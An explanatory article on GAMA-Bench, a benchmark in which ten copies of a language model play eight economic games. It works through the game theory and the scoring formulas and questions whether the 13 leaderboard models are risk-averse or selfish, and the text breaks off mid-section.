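# Language models in multi-player economic games: what GAMA-Bench measures, and whether models are risk-averse, isolated optimisers

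## What counts as selfish, cooperative or cautious play in a multi-player game?

GAMA-Bench (also written γ-Bench) is a test of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make choices when the result also depends on what others choose. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of a model play each of eight classic games without communicating, and scored their play. They explained some of the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 in terms of "conservative strategies" and a "risk-averse preference". A reader could easily generalise from this that language models are risk-averse, isolated optimisers, which play safe, pursue their own score and take no account of anyone else. Testing that claim requires some game theory, where "selfish" and "cautious" have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

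Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the standard definition of a game, which consists of two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. The social welfare of an outcome is the sum of all the players' payoffs. In experiments, payoffs are usually money or tokens.

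### A public goods game with ten players

Take ten players with 20 tokens each. Every player secretly decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they contributed. Economists use this game to study free-riding, which means taking a share of a common benefit without contributing to it. If a player contributes *c* tokens and the whole group contributes *C*, that player ends with

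20 − *c* + (2 × *C*)/10.

A contributed token becomes two tokens in the pot, and a tenth of that, 0.2 tokens, comes back to the giver. The giver is therefore down 0.8. In general, with *N* players and a multiplier *R*, each contributed token changes its giver's payoff by *R*/*N* − 1, which is negative whenever *R* is smaller than *N*. The payoffs for a player who gives everything or nothing look like this:

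| Other players who give all 20 tokens | Payoff from keeping 20 | Payoff from giving 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 44 | 28 |
| 9 | 56 | 40 |

Keeping earns a player 16 more tokens than giving in every row. This makes it a dominant choice, one that earns more than the alternatives whatever the others do. All ten players keeping their tokens is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Everyone giving is not an equilibrium, because any one player could switch to keeping and go from 40 tokens to 56. The other nine would then drop to 36 each, and the total would fall from 400 to 380.

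Yet if everyone keeps everything, each player ends with 20, and if everyone gives everything, each ends with 40. The game is a social dilemma because each player gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. A player who gives everything needs four others to do the same just to get back to 20, and at least five to end with more.

Good play therefore depends on the standard used to judge it. Huang's (2025) slides on GAMA-Bench, *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, list several: the best strategy for self-interest, the best for social welfare, and what humans choose. Contributing nothing is the best play here for self-interest but the worst for social welfare, since the group's total is 200 plus whatever the players contribute.

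"Selfish" and "cooperative" accurately describe keeping and giving tokens, but they are less reliable as descriptions of a player's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that since the 1950s economists have mostly used "utility" for whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. A generous player maximises utility in this sense just as a greedy one does, so maximising is selfish only when the player is maximising its own tokens.

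Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, represent mixed motives as a weighted sum of the player's own payoff, with weight α, and a payoff that the group shares, with weight 1 − α. If the shared payoff is the group's total, giving one token lowers the player's own payoff by 0.8 and raises the shared payoff by 1, so giving increases the weighted sum whenever 1 − α > 0.8α, or α < 5/9. A player who weights the two payoffs equally therefore maximises the weighted sum by giving everything away.

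A bad result for the group also doesn't prove that its members were selfish. The Stanford entry describes soldiers in a battle line who each reason that standing their ground is unlikely to decide the battle and may well get them killed. If they all reason this way, the line breaks, even if every one of them is brave and would prefer that they all stand and fight.

### Games in which the trouble is mismatch

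In a coordination game, players do well only if their choices fit together, and they can fail even when their interests don't conflict. The usual example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing.

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, ran a version for money, with two plainly labelled options. In the language of the hunt, a player's payoffs in euros were:

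| Own choice | Other player chooses hare | Other player chooses stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hare | 20 | 15 |
| Stag | 5 | 25 |

Neither choice is dominant. Both players hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, though the stag pays each of them 5 euros more. A player's best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other player hunts the stag. Hunting the stag pays 5 + 20*p* euros on average and hunting hares pays 20 − 5*p*, so the stag pays more when *p* is above 0.6. A selfish player who is 90% sure that the other will hunt the stag will therefore hunt it too. A selfless player who is only 50% sure may choose hares, which leaves both players better off if the other also hunts hares.

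Some coordination games require players to choose differently. Bruttel and colleagues also used a market-entry game of this kind. If only one player enters, that player earns 25 euros and the other earns 20. If both enter, they earn 5 each, and if both stay out, they earn 15 each. Both players do better when exactly one enters, but the rules don't determine which one.

One solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If each player enters with probability 0.4, entering and staying out both pay the other player 17 euros on average, so neither gains by changing their probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a poor one, because when the two players coordinate well, even the one who earns less gets 20 euros. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats matching and differentiating as separate skills because players who reason alike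 may find it easy to make the same choice and hard to make different ones.

### Caution about chance and caution about people

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. Suppose a player can either take 18 tokens or toss a coin for 40 tokens or nothing. The toss is worth 20 tokens on average, but a risk-averse player may still take the 18.

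Economists represent this with a curved utility function, such as the square root, in which each extra token adds less utility than the one before. With the square root, the sure 18 tokens have a utility of about 4.24, while the toss has an average utility of half the square root of 40, or about 3.16. A sure 10 tokens would have the same utility, so 10 tokens is the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure amount the player would accept in its place. A risk-neutral player, whose utility function is a straight line, has a certainty equivalent of 20 tokens.

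Strategic uncertainty, by contrast, means not knowing what the other players will choose. Crawford's (1997) *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* discusses experiments in which people played coordination games repeatedly, uncertain only about each other's choices. A player in such a game can be cautious without disliking gambling, just because they are pessimistic about what the others will do.

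In the stag hunt, an observer who sees only that a player chose the hare can't tell whether the player is risk-averse or just doubts that the other player will hunt the stag. A risk-neutral player who gives the other a 50% chance of hunting the stag takes the hare, because it pays 17.5 euros on average and the stag pays 15. At 65%, the stag pays more on average, 18 euros against 16.75, so the risk-neutral player switches to it. A risk-averse player with the square-root utility function still takes the hare.

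To separate them, Bruttel and colleagues asked people for their certainty equivalents in both games and in lotteries with the same possible payoffs, some with known odds and some with unknown odds. The median participant neither liked nor disliked strategic uncertainty for its own sake, but was pessimistic about getting the better payoff in the stag hunt and optimistic about it in the market-entry game. So these players' caution varied with the game, which makes it hard to infer a fixed temperament from a few choices.

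In the public goods game, attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice of a player who cares only about their own tokens. Keeping the tokens leaves that player 16 tokens better off than contributing them, whatever the others do, so a reckless player and a cautious one would both keep them.

### Larger groups, repeated rounds and silence

Coordination gets harder as the group grows. In a ten-player version of the stag hunt with the same payoffs as before, the stag escapes unless all ten take part. A player who is 90% sure that each of the other nine will take part, and thinks that they decide independently, should put the chance that all nine do at 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. That is well short of the 60% needed, which would require nearly 95% confidence in each of them.

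Adding players also increases the number of possibilities to consider. Nine other players can divide between two options in ten ways, counting only how many choose each, and among three options in 55 ways. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that this growth may be why the models they tested had more trouble in teams than in pairs. In a public goods game, a larger group also weakens the incentive to give. If the pot is doubled and split equally, each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to its giver in a group of four and 0.2 in a group of ten.

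When a game is repeated, past rounds give players evidence about each other, and if the game has no known end, a player may cooperate now to keep others cooperating later. But when everyone knows which round is the last, this reason to cooperate can disappear. Players who care only about their own tokens give nothing in the final round, so there is no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

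Retaliation in a large group also harms players other than its target. A player who withholds 20 tokens to punish one free-rider takes 4 tokens from each of the nine other players. In games where players need to choose differently from one another, learning from the last round can also lead to bad outcomes. If everyone avoids a market because it was crowded, it will be empty in the next round, and if everyone then enters because it was empty, it will be crowded again. Reasoning further about the other players may not help, because, as Bruttel and colleagues point out, the best choice in an entry game switches between entering and staying out with each additional step of reasoning.

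Talking before the game would solve some of these problems. In the stag hunt, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, players who talk first can reassure one another that hunting the stag is not very risky, even if what they say isn't binding. Promises do less in a public goods game, in theory, because a player still earns 16 more tokens by keeping their own after everyone has promised to give. In a non-communicative game, players choose without exchanging messages and learn about each other only from the rules and the reported results. They may still coordinate if one option stands out because of its name or past experience, but each has to guess that it stands out to the others too.

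Researchers use such games to test language models partly because, as Huang and colleagues argue, a few rules can represent many real decisions, the Nash equilibrium provides a benchmark, and changing the numbers in a game creates variants that a model is less likely to have seen in training. The tests also have a practical purpose, since Sinishaw and colleagues observe that several agents in one system often run on the same model without shared memory, and that the communication channel between them, for instance in a team of robots, may be unreliable or missing.

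### Three claims in one description

Summaries of the field disagree about how models play games that reward self-interest. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), a survey, reported early experiments in which models were skilled at these games and less adept at coordinating with others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book, also finds models poor at coordination, but calls them "surprisingly cooperative" in games that reward self-interest. A conclusion about selfishness can therefore change while the one about coordination stays the same. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of 24 games with mixed motives, similarly found that scoring outcomes alone misses hidden risk profiles. Calling a model a "risk-averse, isolated optimiser" makes three claims, that it is risk-averse, that it is isolated and that it optimises, and each needs separate evidence.

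One explanation for cautious play is that the model avoids gambles. Evidence for this has to come from choices between sure and uncertain payoffs where the model's expectations about other players are known or irrelevant.

Another possibility is that the model maximises its own payoff. The public goods game is a good test of this, because a model that understands the rules and still contributes is giving up tokens it could have kept. If the model has misread the rules, its contributions aren't evidence of its motives.

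The remaining claim is that the model ignores the other players, so its choices stay the same even when theirs change or it has reason to expect them to change. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about maximising in games such as the stag hunt or the market-entry game, where the option that pays more depends on what the others do. In a public goods game, a model can ignore everyone else and still play perfectly for itself, because its best choice never depends on them.

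## How does GAMA-Bench run and score its eight games?

Whether GAMA-Bench supports any of these three claims depends on what its scores measure. Each score summarises what ten players did, such as how many tokens they kept or how far they bid below an item's value to them. Most of the formulas are simple enough that a reader can calculate the players' average choice from a published score.

### How a game runs

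Huang and colleagues fill all ten seats in a game with copies of one model, which is called self-play. In six of the games, the players choose simultaneously for 20 rounds. In the other two, they take turns until the game produces a result. The researchers ran every game five times and averaged the scores. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's sampled answers are, to 1. The ten copies may act differently because the same prompt can produce different answers at that setting, and because the players' histories diverge once play begins.

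GPT-4 wrote the prompts from descriptions of the games in academic papers and on Wikipedia, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Each prompt contains the rules, a goal for the player, the results so far and instructions for answering in JSON, a text format that a program can read. A player in the public goods game, for example, returns a field labelled "tokens contributed" with a whole number. The default prompts ask only for the JSON answer, with no written reasoning before it.

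Players learn about each other only from the results so far, and how much they see depends on the game. In the public goods game, everyone sees what each player gave and now holds. In the auction, they see the winning bid and the price, but not the losing bids. Every player also knows that the simultaneous games last 20 rounds, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this may lead them to cooperate early and betray at the end.

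The code in CUHK-ARISE's *GAMA-Bench* (2023), the project's public repository, lets a user mix different models, type in a human player's choices or add players who repeat a fixed answer. The leaderboard scores, however, all come from self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. Counting wins would reveal little in self-play, because when one copy wins, another loses. The scoring formulas instead compare the players' choices with a reference strategy, usually a Nash equilibrium, and rescale the result to between 0 and 100.

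Huang and colleagues sort the games into three groups. They call a game "cooperative" if its Nash equilibrium also maximises social welfare. In the "betraying" games, the equilibrium typically lowers social welfare because players gain by betraying the others. In the two "sequential" games, players take turns. These labels are the benchmark's own. Game theorists normally call a game cooperative when the players can make binding agreements, which none of these eight games allows.

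### The "cooperative" games

In *guess 2/3 of the average*, players pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the winning number about 33. But if everyone worked this out and picked 33, the winning number would fall to 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, where all ten players tie.

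The reference choice is therefore 0, and the score is 100 minus the average number chosen, so players who always pick 0 score 100. GPT-4 Turbo, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 91.6, which means its choices averaged 8.4. For comparison, Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel in which people's choices averaged 36.73, which would score 63.3.

A low number isn't always a good guess, though. Suppose nine players pick 50 and the tenth picks 0. The average is 45 and the target is 30, so the nine win because 50 is closer to 30 than 0 is. The tenth player could have won with 32. The formula still gives the 0 a perfect score, because it measures distance from the equilibrium, not success against the other players.

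In the *El Farol bar* game, each player chooses to go to a bar or stay home. Going earns 10 points if no more than 60% of the players go (six out of ten), and nothing if more do. Staying home always earns 5. Huang and colleagues ran one version in which everyone learns the attendance afterwards and another in which only players who went learn it. They scored only the second.

GAMA-Bench's reference strategy for the bar game is for each player to go with a probability of 60%. The game has many Nash equilibria in which players choose without randomising, although the paper says it has none. They occur whenever exactly six of the ten players go and the other four stay home. A player at the bar who switched would drop from 10 points to 5, and a player at home who switched would overcrowd the bar and drop from 5 to 0. The game has no equilibrium in which all ten players make the same choice with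 certainty.

To compute the score, the researchers take the share of players who went in each round and measure its distance from 0.6, in either direction. If *g* is the average distance, the score is

100 × (0.6 − *g*)/0.6.

If attendance were the same in every round, the results would be:

| Players at the bar | Points earned by all ten players together | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
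| 3 | 65 | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 100 |
| 7 | 15 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 33.3 |

A higher score in this game does not always mean more points for the players. The score is 0 when all ten players stay home and earn 50 points in total, but 33.3 when they all go and earn nothing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.0, which corresponds to an average distance of about 0.46 from the target. Even a full bar is only 0.4 away, so in some rounds at most one player can have gone.

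Players who follow the reference strategy also fall short of 100, scoring about 80. If ten players each go with a probability of 60%, independently of one another, attendance misses six by an average of 1.2 players. Ten players who each toss a fair coin would score about 75, roughly the same as the best of the 13 models on the leaderboard. A score of 100 requires exactly six players to go every time, so the players would have to coordinate on who goes.

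In *Divide the dollar*, players bid for shares of a pot of 100 golds, the game's currency. If the bids total 100 or less, each player receives what they bid; otherwise, nobody receives anything. The reference strategy is an equal split, in which each player bids 10.

The score is 100 minus the average distance between the sum of the bids and 100, with a minimum of 0. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 98.1 means the sum of its bids missed 100 by an average of 1.9 golds. Players would score 0 if they all bid nothing or all bid 20.

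The score depends only on the sum of the bids, so a round in which one player bids 91 and the other nine bid 1 each also scores 100. That division is a Nash equilibrium too, since raising any bid would leave everyone with nothing, and lowering one would only reduce that player's share. The formula treats overshooting and undershooting alike, so a total of 101 scores 99, the same as a total of 99, even though it leaves every player with nothing.

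### The "betraying" games

The default *public goods game* is the one worked through earlier, with 20 new tokens for each player in every round. The reference strategy is the dominant choice, to contribute nothing. If *c* is the average contribution, the score is

100 × (20 − *c*)/20.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2, which means the players kept 89.2% of their tokens and contributed 10.8%, or about 2.2 of their 20 tokens per round. At this rate, ten players would contribute 432 of their 4,000 tokens over a 20-round run.

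Those contributions raised the players' average earnings from 20 tokens per round to about 22.2, out of a possible 40. Under the scoring rule that the project adopted in April 2024, a score of 100 therefore means that the group earned the lowest possible total, and a score of 0 means that it earned the highest. Because the score is an average, the same 89.2 could come from ten players who each gave about two tokens per round, or from players who gave a lot at first and then stopped.

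In the *diner's dilemma*, ten people split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a costly dish or a cheap one. The costly dish costs 20 and gives the diner 20 points of enjoyment, while the cheap dish costs 10 and gives 15. Someone dining alone should order the cheap dish, because it leaves a surplus of 5 and the costly one leaves none.

A diner who switches to the costly dish gains 5 points of enjoyment and adds 10 to the bill, but pays only 1 of that 10 because the diners split the bill. The switch therefore leaves the diner 4 points better off, whatever the others order. If everyone orders the costly dish, however, each diner ends with a surplus of 0, compared with 5 if everyone orders the cheap one.

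The reference strategy is to order the costly dish, and the score is the percentage of orders that were for it. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.9 means that its copies chose the costly dish roughly nine times in the 1,000 orders of its five runs. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B got the worst possible score, 0, because its copies ordered the cheap dish every time, even though this is the best possible result for the ten diners.

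In the *sealed-bid auction*, each player receives a random valuation between 0 and 200 every round, which is what the item is worth to them. Players bid secretly, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The winner gains the valuation minus the price, so players can only gain by bidding less than their valuation, which is called bid shading. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, but they leave it out of the score. In that version, bidding the full valuation is an equilibrium.

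The score is the average percentage by which players bid below their valuations. It is 0 if players bid their full valuations and 100 if they all bid nothing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.2, so its bids were on average about 24% below its valuations. All the models face the same sequence of random valuations, so none gets an easier set.

The benchmark's reference strategy is to bid below the valuation, without specifying by how much, so bidding further below it always scores higher. Auction theory does specify an amount. Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and a player's nine rivals each bid 90% of theirs. If the player has a valuation of *v* and bids *b*, winning brings a gain of *v* − *b*, and the chance of winning is proportional to *b*⁹, because all nine rivals have to bid less. The average gain is therefore proportional to (*v* − *b*) × *b*⁹, which is largest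 when *b* is 90% of *v*. If everyone bids 90%, nobody gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral players, but it would score 10 out of 100 on the benchmark.

"Betraying" is also an odd name for a game like this one, because the party that loses when everyone bids low is the seller, who isn't one of the ten players.

### The games played in turns

*Battle royale* is a shooting contest in which the last survivor wins. The ten players hit their targets with probabilities of 35%, 40% and so on up to 80%, and everyone knows these rates. The least accurate player shoots first and the most accurate last. Bullets are unlimited, and a player may miss on purpose.

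The reference strategy is to shoot at the most accurate opponent still alive, and the score is the percentage of turns on which players did so. GPT-4 Turbo's copies scored 86.8. A player who never shoots at that opponent scores 0, whether they shoot at someone else or miss deliberately.

But a deliberate miss can be the best move. Huang and colleagues describe a game with three survivors in which the player whose turn it was should have missed, leaving the next player to shoot at the strongest one. Their formula, which they chose for simplicity, would have counted that miss as a failure. Results also vary a lot between runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 35.7 in one and 100 in another.

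In the *pirate game*, ten pirates divide 100 gold coins. The most senior pirate proposes a division and everyone votes, including the proposer. If at least half accept, the game ends. If not, they throw the proposer overboard and the next most senior pirate makes a proposal. Each pirate wants above all to survive, then to get as much gold as possible, and then, if it affects neither, to see others go overboard.

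The reference strategy comes from working backwards. When two pirates are left, the senior one's own vote is half the total, so that pirate can take all 100 coins. When three are left, the proposer needs one more vote and can get it by giving one coin to the most junior pirate, who would otherwise get nothing. By the same reasoning, the most senior of ten pirates should keep 96 coins and give one each to the third, fifth, seventh and ninth, who would get nothing if the proposal failed.

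This proposal wins with exactly five votes out of ten, but the rules in the prompt cover only a majority accepting or a majority rejecting it, not a tie.

Proposals and votes each count for half of the score. For a proposal, the researchers add up how many coins each pirate's share differs from the reference division. A perfect match earns 50 points, and the largest possible difference, 200 coins, earns none. Votes earn up to 50 points, according to the percentage that were correct. A sample game played by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, went as follows:

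| Proposal | Difference from the reference, in coins | Correct votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most senior pirate keeps all 100 | 8 | 9 of 9 |
| The next keeps 99 and gives 1 away | 6 | 6 of 8 |
| The next keeps 50, gives 44 to the most junior and 1 each to the other six | 94 | 4 of 7 |

The average difference is 36 coins, which earns 41 points for the proposals. The voters were right 19 times out of 24, or 79.2%, which earns 39.6 points. The total is 80.6, which is high given that the crew threw two proposers overboard. A proposal to keep everything loses only 2 of its 50 points because it is 8 coins away from the reference, even though it is sure to fail against voters who understand the game.

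The rule for judging votes also wrongly counts accepting two or more coins as correct for every voter. The second most senior pirate should refuse such an offer, because that pirate becomes the proposer if the first proposal fails and can then keep 96 coins.

### The 13 models on the leaderboard

The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight game scores. Huang and colleagues suggest making the games harder once models score above 90. But ten players who follow the auction equilibrium described above would score 10 in that game, so even with 100 in each of the other seven, their overall score would be 88.75.

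The models come from OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Mistral (Mixtral). The dates in the table are those of the model versions or their first announcement. Numbers such as 70B are a model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Overall | Guess | Dollar | Bar | Diner | Public goods | Auction | Battle | Pirate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
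| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024) | 69.8 | 95.4 | 93.8 | 37.2 | 35.9 | 100.0 | 26.9 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | 66.7 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 90.9 | 20.8 | 67.3 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Jul 2024) | 65.9 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 59.7 | 48.1 | 90.6 | 15.7 | 77.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Jan 2024) | 62.4 | 91.6 | 98.1 | 23.0 | 0.9 | 89.2 | 24.2 | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Apr 2024) | 62.4 | 83.6 | 79.0 | 39.3 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 84.3 |
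| Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) | 61.8 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 20.5 | 14.4 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2 72B (Jun 2024) | 56.7 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 2.5 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Jul 2024) | 56.0 | 85.5 | 56.4 | 75.7 | 59.3 | 19.6 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Dec 2023) | 45.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 33.5 | 3.1 | 68.5 | 31.6 | 16.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 45.1 | 68.5 | 70.3 | 64.3 | 1.4 | 43.5 | 7.6 | 35.7 | 69.5 |
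| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024) | 44.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 2.8 | 38.9 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 71.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Dec 2023) | 43.4 | 91.8 | 1.2 | 66.8 | 76.4 | 27.6 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023) | 42.7 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 19.5 | 68.4 |

Readers can infer little about how a model plays from its overall score. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B both score 62.4, but Mixtral's copies ordered the costly dish about 80% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo's almost never did. The smallest Llama model scores best in the bar game and the auction but nearly worst in the public goods game.

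Small differences in rank also mean little. GPT-4o is 0.8 points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, but its overall score ranged from 61.5 to 73.6 across five runs, and its score in the bar game ranged from 41.7 to 95.0.

Published summaries of the ranking conflict. The abstract of Huang and colleagues' paper lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B as the top three and omits GPT-4o, probably because the team didn't add that model until November 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that GPT-4 outperforms the other models, but the current table doesn't show this.

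All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, so by late 2026 they are several generations old. In their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that limited time and money had kept them from testing Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and promised to add more models. CUHK-ARISE's update log, which runs to January 2025, lists no additions after GPT-4o.

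Newer models have played similar games in other studies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes public goods games, a diner's dilemma and an El Farol bar game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also uses the diner's dilemma and the bar game, with models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its players make public promises before they choose, and its diner's dilemma has different prices and values. Results from these studies can't go into the table above because the rules and measurements differ.

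### What was new about the benchmark

Earlier studies had already put language models into games with more than two players. Huang and colleagues compare GAMA-Bench with 16 earlier studies and mark five as multi-player. One of these is *MAgIC* (2023), in which Lin Xu, Zhiyuan Hu and colleagues tested models in five scenarios. Two are party games, Chameleon and Undercover, in which players give clues about a secret word and try to work out who doesn't know it or has a different one. In another, three airlines negotiate how to share an airport's costs. The other two are a public goods game and a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates with the others or betrays them.

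*MAgIC*, an earlier benchmark, tests each model against opponents that all run on GPT-4, so it can report a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, won 57.2% of the time. *MAgIC* also scores seven abilities, including deception, coordination and "rationality". It too counts self-interested play as good play, because it defines rationality as the share of rounds in which a model betrays the others or contributes the least to the common pool. GPT-4 Turbo scored 78.1% on rationality, and Meta's older Llama 2 70B scored 5.2%.

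GAMA-Bench added larger groups, with ten players in every game, and games that need no conversation. Its scoring formulas adjust when a user changes a game's numbers, such as the bar's capacity or the fraction in the guessing game. If the target in the guessing game is above the average, for instance, the reference choice becomes 100 instead of 0. In the public goods game, the reference strategy becomes contributing everything once each contributed token returns more than one token to its giver.

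In *MAgIC*, every model faces the same GPT-4 opponents, so differences in results reflect each model's own play more directly, but a model that does well against GPT-4 might do badly against others. In GAMA-Bench's self-play, changing the model changes all ten players at once. A model that bids cautiously in divide the dollar also has nine cautious opponents, so its score depends on how the copies' bids combine as well as on how each copy would play against someone else.

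## What did the models do, and why were they called risk-averse?

Huang and colleagues called versions of GPT-4 "risk-averse", mostly to explain GPT-4 Turbo's scores. They studied the older GPT-3.5 most closely, and it played quite differently, with erratic choices from round to round and frequent generosity.

### GPT-3.5 reacted to the last round

The researchers examined in detail one run of each game played by the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They concluded that the model's choices depended mainly on the result of the previous round, not on reasoning about the best strategy.

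In the first round of Divide the dollar, for example, the ten copies bid in line with an equal split of 10 golds each, so everyone received their bid. They then bid more, which took the total over 100, so nobody received anything. They went back to safer bids, and the cycle began again. Averaged over many rounds, the bids added up to about 100, but the total in a single round missed 100 by about 32 golds on average.

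In the bar game, the copies tended to go in the first round, found the bar overcrowded and then preferred to stay home. In the scored version, players who stay home don't learn how many others went, and the copies didn't discover until about the sixth round that there was space again. Their attendance eventually steadied at a lower level than in the version where everyone sees the result.

Reacting to the last round works better in the guessing game. The copies started at or near 50, as if the target were the average and not two-thirds of it, but their choices then fell steadily. The winning number is always below the average, so players who move towards the last winning number also move towards the equilibrium at 0.

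GPT-3.5 bid about 15% below its valuations in the auction. It also bid below them in the unscored version, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding low in that version doesn't change the price the winner pays, so it can only cause a player to lose an item worth buying.

### Was GPT-3.5 cooperating?

In the public goods game, the copies of GPT-3.5 swung between contributing nothing and contributing everything, and their contributions rose over the rounds. They gave an average of 11.8 of their 20 tokens, so each player earned about 31.8 tokens per round, compared with 20 if everyone had kept everything.

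The copies also ordered the cheap dish 96% of the time in the diner's dilemma, although a diner always scores 4 points more by ordering the costly one. Huang and colleagues call this "spontaneous cooperation" because it made the group better off without any communication. The same behaviour gave GPT-3.5 low scores in both games, because the benchmark mainly studies the best strategy for self-interest, according to Huang's slides.

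The diner's dilemma was an exception. Huang and colleagues report that one copy consistently betrayed the others by ordering the costly dish. If one diner does this and nine order the cheap dish, the bill is 110 and each pays 11. The diner with the costly dish gets a surplus of 9, and the others each get 4, instead of the 5 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish. But "consistently" is too strong, because a score of 4 in this run means that only eight of the ten players' 200 orders were for the costly dish. Even if the same copy placed all eight, it chose the cheap dish in 12 of the 20 rounds.

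A further experiment casts doubt on whether the contributions to the public pot were cooperation. Huang and colleagues changed the number the organiser multiplies the pot by, and GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts each time, even when the multiplier was zero. Contributing then helps nobody, because the tokens in the pot disappear. The researchers took this as a sign that the model didn't understand the rules.

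Llama 3.1 70B responded more sensibly to the same change. It contributed about 5% of its tokens when the pot was multiplied by zero and about 17% when it was multiplied by four. Gemini 1.5 Pro contributed nothing at any multiplier, even though at a multiplier of four a group of ten would have earned four times as much by giving everything as by giving nothing.

GPT-3.5 had a similar problem in the bar game, where its copies went to the bar about half the time regardless of the bar's capacity. Huang and colleagues concluded they were choosing at random. A model that plays like this can look cooperative or cautious in one version of a game without having either tendency.

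### The case for calling GPT-4 Turbo cautious

GPT-4 Turbo's play was much steadier. Its copies mostly stayed away from the bar, almost always ordered the cheap dish and contributed about a tenth of their tokens to the public pot. In the auction, they bid about 24% below their valuations.

Huang and colleagues attribute all four results to caution. They explain the low scores in the bar game and the diner's dilemma by "conservative strategies favoring staying at home and spending less money". They say the model avoided the risk of bidding either high or low in the auction. They also use caution to explain a good score, writing that a "risk-averse preference" kept GPT-4 from investing in the public pot.

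The GAMA-Bench paper extends the explanation to two other models. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama on the leaderboard, finished behind the 70B version, and the paper attributes this to an "overly conservative strategy" in the bar game. The bar game does account for the ranking, since the larger model would have finished ahead without it. An appendix also describes GPT-4o as having "inherent risk-averse tuning" and quotes its reasoning that if it contributes nothing to the pot, "I will have no loss".

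The explanation has some appeal because it links choices that would otherwise seem inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo's copies made the selfish choice to keep their tokens, but also the cooperative choice to order the cheap dish. A preference for spending little would lead to both.

Risk aversion is a weaker explanation in the auction. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 24.2 was the fourth highest of the 13 models, so there was no poor result to explain. In the bar game, a lack of information might have kept the copies at home as much as caution did. A copy that stayed home earned its 5 points but got no information about the attendance, so it had no new reason to go.

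Caution would be easiest to see in divide the dollar, because everyone loses everything if the bids add up to even one gold over 100. Players worried about this would leave a margin, perhaps by bidding 9 golds instead of 10. But GPT-4 Turbo's bids totalled within 2 golds of 100 on average, so its ten copies left a margin of no more than about 0.2 golds each.

As well as describing the models as cautious, Huang and colleagues warn users in their broader impact statement that current models "often display self-interested behavior in decision-making", which may not be best for social welfare. The two social dilemmas on the leaderboard allow a rough test of this second claim.

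### Thrifty more often than selfish

Keeping tokens in the public goods game and ordering the costly dish in the diner's dilemma are both dominant choices. A model that cared only about its own payoff, and understood the rules, would do both. One that wanted the best result for the group would do neither. Sorting the 13 models by what they did more than half the time gives this picture:

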